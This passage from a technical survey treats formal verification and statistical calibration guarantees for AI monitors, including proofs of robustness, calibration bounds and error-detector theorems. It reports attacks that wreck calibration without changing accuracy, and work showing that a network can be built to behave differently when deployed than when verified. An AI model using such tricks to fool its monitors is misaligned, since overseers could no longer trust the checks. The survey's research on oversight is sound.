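The input region must also be chosen carefully. Abu Zaid and colleagues consider a handwritten-digit classifier that should have high confidence in any image it labels 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier searches every possible image, and the counterexamples it found were meaningless noise, for which an operator would hardly mind low confidence. VeriFlow adds a second network that models which images are typical, built so that solvers can handle it, and limits the search to the most typical share of images. An engineer can learn more about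 real weaknesses from the resulting counterexamples. However, the second network must now be trusted too, because the proof covers "typical" inputs as that network defines them.

Choosing the region is even harder for a monitor on a language model. In a simple probe, each activation appears only once in the weighted sum, so if each has its own independent range, interval propagation gives the exact range of the sum with very little computation. But operators care about prompts, and nobody can tell from the probe alone which activations a set of prompts will produce. Finding out would require bounding the language model's activations too.

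### Comparing two inputs

A proof about the neighbourhood of one input does not cover inputs elsewhere. A global guarantee would have to cover every pair of nearby inputs. The obvious guarantee, that nearby inputs always receive the same label, is false for any useful classifier, because some nearby inputs will lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two labels.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, get around this by demanding a stable label only where confidence is high. For a tolerance ε and a confidence threshold κ, the property is:

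for all *x* and *x′*: if *x′* is within ε of *x* and confidence(*x*) > κ, then label(*x*) = label(*x′*)

The network may change its label near a boundary only if its confidence there is at most κ. A monitor should ideally have a similar property, so that an input with a high score is never right next to one that gets a different verdict.

To check the property, Athavale and colleagues join two copies of the network into one larger network and ask a solver called Marabou for a pair of inputs that violates it. Marabou only accepts constraints made of straight pieces, such as ReLU and "maximum", so they had to approximate softmax:

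1. They rewrite the probability of label *i* as the sigmoid of its logit minus log Σ e^(*z_j*), where the sum runs over the logits *z_j* of all the other labels.
2. They replace that logarithm with simple limits. With *n* labels in total, it lies between the largest of the other logits and that logit plus log(*n* − 1).
3. They replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments, with a maximum error δ of 0.005.

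The approximated confidence of the top label then falls short of the true one by at most

(*n* − 2) / (√(*n* − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

The first term is zero with two labels, 0.17 with three, 0.33 with five and 0.50 with ten. To establish the property for a threshold κ, Marabou must prove it for the approximated network at κ minus this error, and the soundness argument also requires an approximated confidence above 0.5. With ten labels, no threshold below 100% satisfies both conditions. Athavale and colleagues describe the method as limited to networks with two to five outputs. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the first term would be 0.99.

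The experiments tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four public datasets about people, covering credit risk, income, law school results and criminal reoffending. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. A binary search for the lowest provable threshold took 45 seconds. The other three networks satisfied the property at every threshold above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less.

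A variant of the property tests fairness by letting the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. For the reoffending network, which has three outputs and was trained on the COMPAS dataset, the attribute was ethnicity. Marabou found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and proved the property at 0.999 in 171 minutes. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the approximation is too coarse to determine whether it is fair in between.

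The credit network is 71% accurate, and the proof of its stability does not limit how many confident mistakes it can make. A network that never gives high confidence also satisfies the property, because the property's condition is never met. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this and treat calibration as a separate problem.

### Calibration under attack

Calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, so a bound on a single score cannot show whether a network is well calibrated. But if evaluators know which answers in a test set are right and have a bound on every score, they can calculate how bad calibration could become if someone altered the inputs.

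Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that such attacks are practical. They changed images slightly so that an image classifier assigned the same labels with different confidence. For a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%. Accuracy did not change, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

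Emde and colleagues base their certificates on two guarantees for each answer: under any perturbation of length at most *R*, the label stays the same and the confidence stays between limits *l* and *u*. They obtain both by Gaussian smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. They used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a failure probability of 0.001. The guarantees are therefore statistical, and they hold for the smoothed classifier, which is a different and much slower system than the original network.

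The first certified quantity is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score is worst when each right answer has its lowest possible confidence and each wrong answer has its highest. Suppose a right answer has confidence 0.8, with limits 0.7 and 0.9, and a wrong answer has confidence 0.6, with limits 0.5 and 0.7. The Brier score is (0.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.20, and its worst case is (0.3² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.29. This worst-case calculation is exact, given the limits on each confidence.

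The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because errors within a bin can cancel out. If both answers from the example fall into one wide bin, the accuracy there is 50%. The scores that maximize the Brier score are 0.7 and 0.7, which give a calibration error of 0.2. Raising the right answer's score to 0.9 lowers the Brier score but increases the calibration error to 0.3. With several bins, an attacker can also push answers from one bin into another. Emde and colleagues write the worst case as an optimization problem that assigns each answer to a bin and chooses its score, and they solve it approximately.

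The approximation can understate the worst case, because the solver may stop short of the maximum. Emde and colleagues therefore call the result an approximate certificate, and it lacks the guarantee that their Brier formula has.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the approximate worst case grew quickly with the perturbation radius. Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on examples designed to damage calibration. This fine-tuning helped mainly at larger radii. The table shows the best calibration among networks whose certified accuracy (the share of images whose label is correct and provably stable) was within three points of the highest.

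| Perturbation radius | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| Worst-case calibration error, standard adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Worst-case calibration error, after training on calibration attacks | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

Even the better figure at radius 1.00 allows an average gap of 47 points between confidence and accuracy. The calculation also excludes every image whose label the method could not certify at that radius, and attacks are most likely to succeed on those images.

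Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid smoothing and retraining altogether. Their method works on any trained classifier that allows gradient calculations, and bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin separately:

error under attack ≤ error on clean data + sampling term + *L* × *R*

The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is 0.136 for a bin with 100 images. *L* is meant to be the fastest rate at which confidence can change near any image in the bin, so *L* × *R* limits how much a perturbation of length *R* can change the confidence. The bound leaves out images whose confidence is so close to the edge of a bin that an attack could move them into another bin.

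CalCErt estimates *L* from the gradient at each image, which Fillioux and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation. The gradient gives the rate of change at one point, and the function may be steeper nearby. For a monitor with confidence 1/(1 + e^(−20*x*)), the gradient at *x* = 0.3 implies that the confidence changes by at most 0.005 within a distance of 0.1. Moving to *x* = 0.2 actually changes it by 0.016, about three times as much.

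The sampling term also has a gap. It is used in place of the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, but Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for chance and does not limit how many correct answers an attacker can change to wrong ones. CalCErt is therefore better understood as an estimate that needs testing than as a proof.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 medical image datasets with five kinds of perturbation, all at *R* = 0.1. On the eight datasets where the calibration and test images came from similar sources, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with about 30% to 50% for two simpler methods. On the three datasets where the sources differed, it held much less reliably, and for one network it held in only 23% of bins under two of the perturbations. The bounds were also too loose to tell an operator much about a bin's calibration error.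 On those first eight datasets, the average gap between the bound and the measured error was 0.32 to 0.50 for the two smaller of the three vision transformers tested.

### Size and hardness

Exact verification is slow because of the case splits. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give about a billion combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). An efficient method for every such network would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution.

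The best tools can still verify networks much larger than Athavale's 50 neurons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as robustness to small perturbations, but that networks with more than a few million remain a challenge. The benchmarks in the 2026 contest include one named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although inclusion does not mean that the tools solved it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16.

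Verification can in principle extend to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The library beneath α,β-CROWN supports them, and the contest has a benchmark for small vision transformers. Text is harder to handle than images because a model that states its confidence in words runs once for every token, and each chosen token becomes part of the next input. A tiny change in one probability can switch a token and change the rest of the reply. A verifier that follows a continuous range through one run of the network would have to branch at every such choice.

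A proof about a region around a prompt may cover no prompt except the original, because small continuous shifts in the numbers that represent a word usually correspond to no word. The regions that matter are finite sets of edited prompts. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace a single token. An operator could run the model and its monitor on all of them and check each score, which is a proof by enumeration and needs no access to the weights. With two replacements, the number rises to about 475 billion, and there are about 10^94 prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A fixed limit on length keeps the set of prompts finite, so a computer could in principle answer every question about a deterministic model's score on it, but no computer will complete a search of this size. Without a limit, the set is infinite and enumeration never ends.

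Current tools can therefore verify a small monitor even when they cannot verify the system that supplies its inputs. Engineers can prove how a 50-neuron monitor responds to any combination of inputs, provided they accept a specification written in terms of those inputs.

### Whether the verifier is right

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they sometimes return wrong results. The annual contest awards a tool 10 points for each correct result and deducts 150 for each incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

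Even checking a counterexample is complicated, because the specification describes exact numbers while the network rounds after each floating-point operation. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property and another could receive credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the specified region. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

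Rounding can also make the deployed network behave differently from the one in the proof. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated left to right, because the 1 is lost in the first sum, but it gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, so a deployed network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound those of the deployed network. They also show that someone who knows the deployment environment can design a network that behaves very differently there than in the version the verifier examined, and that existing verifiers do not detect this. A proof with a comfortable margin is probably much safer than that result suggests if the network comes from a trusted source,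 but a proof about a monitor downloaded from an unknown source also needs to cover the deployment environment.

One response is to verify the code that runs, since it can behave differently from the function it implements. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but slightly lower at about 15.000003. They tested eight general software verifiers on 912 cases, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of the cases, incorrect on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

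Another response is to prove that the verification method is sound. A method such as DeepPoly has one rule for each operation in a network, which computes bounds on the operation's outputs from bounds on its inputs. A rule is sound if the true outputs always fall within the computed bounds whenever the inputs fall within theirs. Experts usually prove this by hand for each new method, but Singh and colleagues automate the proof with a tool called ProveSound. An engineer writes the rules in a small special-purpose language, and ProveSound uses a constraint solver to check them against a symbolic network that represents any part of a real network to which a rule could apply. The result holds for networks of any architecture, but it covers only the mathematics of the rules, not the large libraries that implement them, including the one α,β-CROWN is built on.

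A third approach is to choose a method simple enough to verify along with its code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their program certifies that no perturbation of length up to ε can change the label a network gives an input. For each pair of labels, it computes an upper limit *L* on how much the gap between their logits can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an output if the top label's logit exceeds every other label's logit by more than ε times the *L* for that pair.

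If *a* and *b* are the inputs in the example at the start of this section, the gap 4*a* − 2*b* changes by at most √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, per unit of distance. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 the gap is 3, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can change it by at most 0.447, so the label cannot change. The confidence therefore stays between 0.928 and 0.969. For a deep network, the program finds the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies the results. ReLU never increases a distance, so it does not raise the product. The program calculates the product once and can then check each new output with little computation.

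Tobler and colleagues had good reason to verify the code, because they found serious faults in an earlier certifier that Leino and colleagues had built on the same idea. One bug made it compute limits that were far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled a digit classifier's weights, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The earlier certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images had correct and robust labels, but they found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any output whose logits were all equal, although the smallest change could alter such a label. In another fault, rounding produced a limit of zero. The earlier design also relied on an approximation method that can underestimate the limits even when programmed correctly.

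The Dafny version rules out all of these by using a slower method that never underestimates and by calculating with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Its proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes that they also use exact arithmetic. A deployed network would normally compute its logits in floating point before passing them to the certifier, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

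## Calibration: what a finite sample can establish

Calibration depends on the tasks and the object-level system as well as the monitor, so evaluators cannot deduce it from a network's weights. They have to estimate it by marking a sample of answers, and the precision of the resulting certificate depends on how many answers they mark.

### From one bin to ten

Suppose a monitor gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 430 of them are right. The observed accuracy is 0.86. If the answers are independent draws from the source that the agent will face in use, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true accuracy is within

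√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.061

of that figure, so between 0.799 and 0.921. This range excludes neither perfect calibration nor nine points of overconfidence.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it uses only the fact that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. An exact binomial calculation on the same 500 answers narrows the range to about 0.83 to 0.89, which excludes perfect calibration, whereas Hoeffding's range does not. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for planning because its margin depends only on the sample size and the confidence level.

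Both calculations assume that the marks are correct. If graders wrongly rejected 20 right answers, the true count was 450 and the monitor's score matched its accuracy exactly. Marking more answers with the same graders would repeat the mistake. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a bound on calibration error for fixed bins when labels are unreliable. The bound contains the usual sampling term, plus a term that does not shrink as the recalibration sample grows.

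A monitor with ten confidence levels needs ten such statements to hold at once. If each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. The standard remedy, the union bound, allows each bin a failure probability of only 0.5%. With 500 answers in every bin, the margin grows from 0.061 to 0.077. Solving the formula for the sample size gives the number of answers needed for a chosen margin:

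| Margin | One bin | Each of ten bins | Ten bins in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 738 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| ±0.02 | 4,612 | 7,490 | 74,900 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 | 29,958 | 299,580 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many answers. Adding bins only slowly increases the number of answers needed in each bin, but every bin needs its own answers, and for open-ended tasks a person may have to grade each answer.

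### What bins hide

A monitor with a continuous score rarely gives the same score twice, so evaluators group nearby scores into bins. Suppose the bin from 0.80 to 0.90 contains 500 answers with a score of 0.82, of which 460 are right, and 500 with a score of 0.88, of which 390 are right. Average confidence and accuracy in the bin are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero. Yet both scores are off by ten points, and the answers with the higher score are less accurate.

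Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the calibration error measured with bins is never higher than the true error and can be far lower. For any set of bins and any continuous score that gives each input its own value, they construct a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, chose the bins with 5,000 more, and measured the error on another 25,000. With 15 bins, the usual number at the time, the measured error was about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

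Finer bins also contain fewer answers, so chance alone produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calculates this effect for a perfectly calibrated monitor whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With *K* bins and a sample of *n* answers much larger than *K*, the measured squared error averages about *K*/(6*n*). For 1,000 answers, the typical gap is about 4 points with 10 bins and about 13 points with 100 bins.

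Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for this inflation. The sample size it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the sample size the usual estimator needs grows linearly. *V-ECE* (2026) compares other estimators, which replace bins with a smooth average over nearby scores. The width of that average affects the estimate much as bin width does.

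### Why continuous scores defeat a general guarantee

Better estimators cannot remove the problem entirely. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that for continuous scores, some calibration guarantees are out of reach with any amount of data. They consider guarantees that are distribution-free, meaning that they hold for every possible source of tasks as long as the draws are independent. Their target is a recalibration method that brings the score within ε of the true accuracy at that score, with probability at least 1 − α, where ε shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The argument runs as follows for temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts all scores with one fitted number:

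1. A calibration guarantee is also a confidence interval. If the new score is within ε of the true accuracy, the interval from ε below the score to ε above it contains the true accuracy.
2. Temperature scaling never maps two different scores to the same value. Knowing the new score is therefore equivalent to knowing the old one, so the interval also covers the true accuracy at the original score.
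3. If the score varies continuously, a sample practically never contains the same value twice. One marked answer per value cannot distinguish a source in which every answer has a 50% chance of being right from a source in which each value is always right or always wrong, in an irregular pattern. In the patterned source, the true accuracy at each value is 0 or 1. An interval that works for every source must therefore contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α.
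4. When outcomes are coin flips, an interval that reliably contains the outcome has to be wide. Gupta and colleagues prove that for some source its average width is at least 0.5 − α.
5. The interval is 2ε wide, so ε is at least half of 0.5 − α, whatever the sample size.

At 95% confidence, no such guarantee can be tighter than plus or minus 22.5 percentage points. Step 3 builds on *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020), which showed that distribution-free intervals for the probability of a label at an individual input cannot be precise. The conclusion applies to every recalibration method that maps different scores to different outputs, including Platt scaling and beta calibration. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that it extends to any method with a fixed number of parameters and a continuous output.

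Assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with the score would rule out irregular sources like the one in step 3. Accuracy at a score of 0.871 is probably close to accuracy at 0.872, and assuming so lets us learn about one value from its neighbours. But Kumar and colleagues point out that such smoothness assumptions cannot be verified in practice, so a certificate that relies on one is guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

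### Rounding restores the guarantee

The theorem does not apply if the monitor has only finitely many confidence levels. Strictly speaking, every program has finitely many, but a 32-bit score has about a billion possible values between 0 and 1, too many for any evaluator to collect enough answers at each. Collecting enough answers is much more feasible for a language model that states its confidence as a whole percentage, because it has at most 101 levels.

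For other monitors, Gupta and colleagues analyse histogram binning. An engineer divides the scores into *B* bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of marked answers there that are right. With probability at least 1 − α, the new scores in all bins are simultaneously within

√(2*V* ln(3*B*/α) / *N*) + 3 ln(3*B*/α) / *N*

of the true accuracy, where *N* is the number of marked answers in the bin and *V* is the observed variance of their outcomes. With ten bins, 5,000 answers in each and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.021 for a bin with 86% accuracy and only 0.009 for a bin with 99%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.024 for both. For small samples the newer formula is worse, with a margin of 0.094 at 500 answers and 86% accuracy, compared with Hoeffding's 0.077.

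The engineer needs separate answers for choosing the bins and for setting the new scores. Gupta and colleagues reserve part of the sample for placing the boundaries so that each bin receives about the same number of answers. This avoids nearly empty bins, whose margins would be too wide to be useful. Their basic bound also requires a sample size fixed in advance. Evaluators who keep marking until the result looks good need a bound that holds at every sample size at once, and Gupta and colleagues provide one that is somewhat wider.

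Rounding also reduces discrimination, because all answers in a bin get the same score and the monitor can no longer rank them. More bins preserve more of the ranking but need more data. Kumar and colleagues reduce the data needed with a hybrid method that fits a smooth function to the scores, divides its outputs into bins, and gives every answer in a bin the average output. The outputs in a bin vary less than right-or-wrong labels do, so fewer answers are enough to estimate their average. For 100 levels and a target error of 0.02, histogram binning needs on the order of 250,000 answers and the hybrid about 2,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the hybrid's error is only guaranteed to be close to that of the best function in the chosen family, so a poor family gives a poor result. The engineer can still measure that error, because the final score has finitely many levels.

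### Distance from calibration

Another way around the impossibility is to prove a weaker property. Suppose a monitor gives every answer a score of 0.5 and half of the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the score of each right answer rises to 0.501 and the score of each wrong answer falls to 0.499, answers at 0.501 are always right and answers at 0.499 are always wrong. The calibration error therefore jumps from 0 to 0.499, although each score changed by only 0.001.

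The distance from calibration avoids such jumps. It is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the monitor perfectly calibrated, which here is at most 0.001. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) uses a version that depends only on pairs of score and outcome. The tester must use a sample of these pairs to distinguish a calibrated monitor from one at distance ε or more. A tolerant tester must also accept monitors that are only slightly miscalibrated, and the paper proves that this requires at least a constant times 1/ε² answers. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives the first testing algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the sample size, so most of the effort goes into marking the answers.

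A version of the distance that accounts for the inputs themselves is much harder to determine. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating it exactly is NP-hard. Estimating it from data requires a sample that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For the 10^94 prompts of exactly 20 tokens, that lower bound is around 10^47 marked answers.

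A small distance from calibration shows that a calibrated monitor with nearly the same scores exists. This is weaker than a guarantee for each score level, so an operator still cannot conclude that answers scored exactly 0.90 are right about 90% of the time.

### Calibration within groups

Calibration at each confidence level is an average over tasks, so a monitor can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of task. Suppose a monitor assigns 80% confidence to 500 programming answers, of which 450 are right, and to 500 legal answers, of which 350 are right. It is calibrated overall, because 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, but its confidence is ten points too low for a programmer using the agent and ten points too high for a lawyer.

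Multicalibration requires calibration at every confidence level within every group in a stated collection, and the groups may overlap. The guarantee for histogram binning holds for any fixed division of the inputs, so it also applies to groups that do not overlap. The engineer makes a separate bin for each combination of group and level. With 20 groups and ten levels there are 200 bins, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,798 answers in each for a margin of 0.05, or about 360,000 in total, compared with 11,990 without groups.

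Overlapping groups make the repair harder. A legal answer written in Spanish belongs to both the legal group and the Spanish-language group, and its single score affects the calibration of both. An algorithm therefore typically adjusts the scores one group at a time, repeating until no group has a large error. The guarantee covers only the listed groups. Extending it to groups of one input each would require the true probability for every input, which distribution-free methods cannot determine.

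### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number *T*, which an engineer fits to marked answers. For a monitor with two labels and a gap *g* between their logits, the new confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)). With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. Any set of flags that a threshold produced before scaling can be produced afterward with a different threshold.

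Even the best single temperature for the sample may leave the scores poorly calibrated. Suppose answers scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time and answers scored 0.60 are right 70% of the time. A temperature above 1 moves both scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves both away from it. The higher score needs to fall and the lower one needs to rise, so no temperature corrects both, however large the sample. Histogram binning could correct both because it treats each bin separately.

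No recalibration method can add information to a score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits a monitor's expected loss into miscalibration, information lost in reducing the input to a score, and uncertainty that remains even with the full input. Recalibration reduces only the miscalibration. In the example with programmers and lawyers, every answer has the same score, so any function of the score gives both groups the same value. A monitor can separate them only if it also receives the subject of the question as input.

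Recalibration needs marked answers too, though logical inconsistencies can sometimes reveal an error without them. If a monitor gives 70% to a statement and 50% to its negation, its average confidence is 60%, but exactly one of the two is true, so its average accuracy is 50%. Across many such pairs, the monitor is overconfident by ten points on average. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) develops certificates from relations like this and proves that no method can repair the score of a single question without marked answers. For example, a monitor that gives 90% to a statement and 10% to its negation is consistent even if it has the two the wrong way round.

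### Machine-checked statistical guarantees

The bounds in this section are proved on paper, but researchers have formalized a good deal of the statistical theory behind them. In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart present MLCert, in which they use the proof assistant Coq to prove Hoeffding's inequality and extend it with a union bound over every setting of a network's parameters. The extended bound holds even when the network is evaluated on its training data, because it covers every network that training could have produced.

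Bagnall and Stewart applied both bounds to small networks that recognize handwritten digits, at a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. A network with 16-bit weights was about 96% accurate. With 40,000 separate test images, MLCert certified an accuracy of at least 94%. With only the 240,000 training images, it certified at least 53%, because the union bound had to cover 2^127,104 parameter settings. Using 2-bit weights greatly reduced the number of settings and raised this second bound to 77%. Coq checks the theorem that turns a count of correct answers into a bound, but an unverified program feeds the images to the network, and a Python script does the final arithmetic on the counts.

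The union bound is useless when the parameters can take infinitely many values. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalized a bound for such cases. Rademacher complexity measures how well some function in a class can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. A class that can match noise closely can also fit a sample by luck. For functions with values between −*b* and *b*, the theorem states that the largest gap between sample average and true average, over the whole class, satisfies

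P(gap ≥ 2 × complexity + ε) ≤ e^(−ε²*n* / (2*b*²))

Their Lean development includes Hoeffding's lemma, McDiarmid's inequality (which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of a sample) and Dudley's entropy integral, which bounds the complexity of a class. To work in Lean, they also had to state conditions under which the largest gap over an uncountable class has a well-defined probability. They could not find these conditions collected in a textbook.

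Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) added about 30,000 lines of Lean in *AI4SLT*. An AI agent wrote the detailed proofs under human direction in about 500 hours. The proofs cover concentration bounds for smooth functions of Gaussian variables, a more general version of Dudley's integral, and error rates for least-squares regression.

None of these developments proves a bound on the calibration of confidence scores, and Sonoda and colleagues' survey of related formalizations lists none. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) has a partly machine-checked theory of "calibration", but it uses the word to mean setting a threshold so that a prediction set contains the right answer often enough. Some of the probabilistic steps are hypotheses in its Lean statements and are proved only on paper.

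A machine-checked version of the ten-bin bound looks feasible. MLCert already contains the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, and ten bins are far fewer than 2^127,104 networks. It still has to be proven that, given the number of answers in each bin, their outcomes are independent draws whose expected value is the bin's true accuracy. Independence between the sampled answers would remain an assumption of the theorem, which evaluators would have to ensure by how they collect the answers.

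## Error detectors: when a flag helps, and when errors can be learned at all

Operators usually act on a monitor's flags by either withholding the flagged answers or trying to correct them. Theorems state exactly when each response improves the results. Applying these theorems requires answers already marked right or wrong, which raises the question of whether a detector could learn to recognize errors without such answers.

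### Withholding flagged answers

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, analyse error-detecting rules for classifiers. Such a rule marks a prediction as an error when the classifier gives a certain label and at least one of several conditions holds. In their example, a classifier labels cars by make and country, and a rule marks "Toyota" as an error if the same car is also labelled "US". Engineers propose the conditions, often from domain knowledge or the output of other models, and an algorithm learns from data which ones to use for each label.

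The analysis takes one label at a time and defines precision as the share of predictions of that label that are right. A condition is error-detecting if precision among the predictions that meet it is no higher than precision overall. We can apply this to the running example by treating every answer the agent gives as a prediction of the same label. The agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, so its overall precision is 0.80. Of the 200 flagged answers, 100 are right, so precision among them is 0.50 and the flag is error-detecting.

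If the harness withholds the flagged answers, then

precision after − precision before = [P(flagged) / P(not flagged)] × [P(wrong | flagged) − P(wrong)]

In the example, the gain is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075, so precision rises from 0.80 to 0.875. The identity doesn't require an independence assumption. Overall precision is a weighted average of the precision of the flagged and unflagged groups, so if the flagged answers are worse than average, the rest must be better than average.

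Withholding therefore raises precision exactly when P(wrong | flagged) is greater than P(wrong), so a flag can help even if it isn't right most of the time. The error signals for word problems mentioned earlier were right 48.8% of the time, so they would help any system that is wrong less often than that. The definition also allows the two probabilities to be equal, so a monitor that flags a fifth of all answers at random counts as error-detecting, although withholding those answers doesn't raise precision.

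The cost is lost recall, where recall is the share of cases with a given true label in which the classifier gives that label:

lost recall = P(right | flagged) × P(flagged) × recall before / precision before

In the example, recall starts at 1 because all 800 right answers reach the user. Recall then falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which equals the false alarm rate, because the harness withholds one right answer in eight. It withholds 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, which helps only if delivering a wrong answer does more harm than delivering a right one does good.

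These results cover a single condition, but a rule may join several with "or". Suppose two conditions each flag 40 answers, of which ten are wrong. Each condition is error-detecting, since 25% is above the overall error rate of 20%. If both flag the same ten wrong answers but different right ones, the joint rule flags 70 answers, of which only 14% are wrong. Withholding those answers lowers precision from 80% to 79.6%, so an engineer has to test the whole rule.

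The identity is exact for the true probabilities, which are unknown. Engineers can count the share of flagged answers in a log of unmarked answers, but they need marked answers to estimate P(wrong | flagged) and P(wrong). For the 1,000 marked tasks in the example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0.395 to 0.605 for P(wrong | flagged) and 0.153 to 0.247 for P(wrong), with 95% confidence that both ranges hold. The ranges don't overlap, so the flag helps. If the share of flagged answers is known to be 20%, the gain in precision is between 3.7 and 11.3 percentage points.

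That conclusion holds for the source of the marked tasks. If the agent moved to tasks it gets wrong 60% of the time, and flagged answers were still wrong 50% of the time, withholding the flagged answers would lower precision by 2.5 points. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant if it stays error-detecting across a stated set of sources. They expect contradictions between labels to qualify.

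### Correcting flagged answers

An agent needs only an informative flag to decide when to withhold an answer, but to correct the answer it needs a better one, which it may not find even when the flag is accurate.

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and returns, and a monitor flags 100 of the messages that the classifier labelled "billing". The classifier labelled another 400 messages "delivery", and 320 of those labels are right. The table shows two possibilities for the true topics of the flagged messages.

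| True category of the 100 flagged messages | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Case B | 20 | 50 | 30 |

In case A, 60 of the 100 flags are right, so 40 of the flagged messages already have the right label. Relabelling all 100 as "delivery" would leave 35 right labels, and relabelling them all as "returns" would leave 25. Without more information to tell the messages apart, it is best to keep the original label. Relabelling them as "delivery" would also reduce that label's precision from 80% to 71% (355 of 500).

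The reclassification theorem of Shakarian and colleagues concerns this last figure. If the flagged items belong to the new category no more often than items that already have its label, giving them that label cannot raise its precision. The proof assumes that no flagged item already has the new label. This is true when a classifier gives each item one label, but it can fail when a classifier gives several, like the one for cars.

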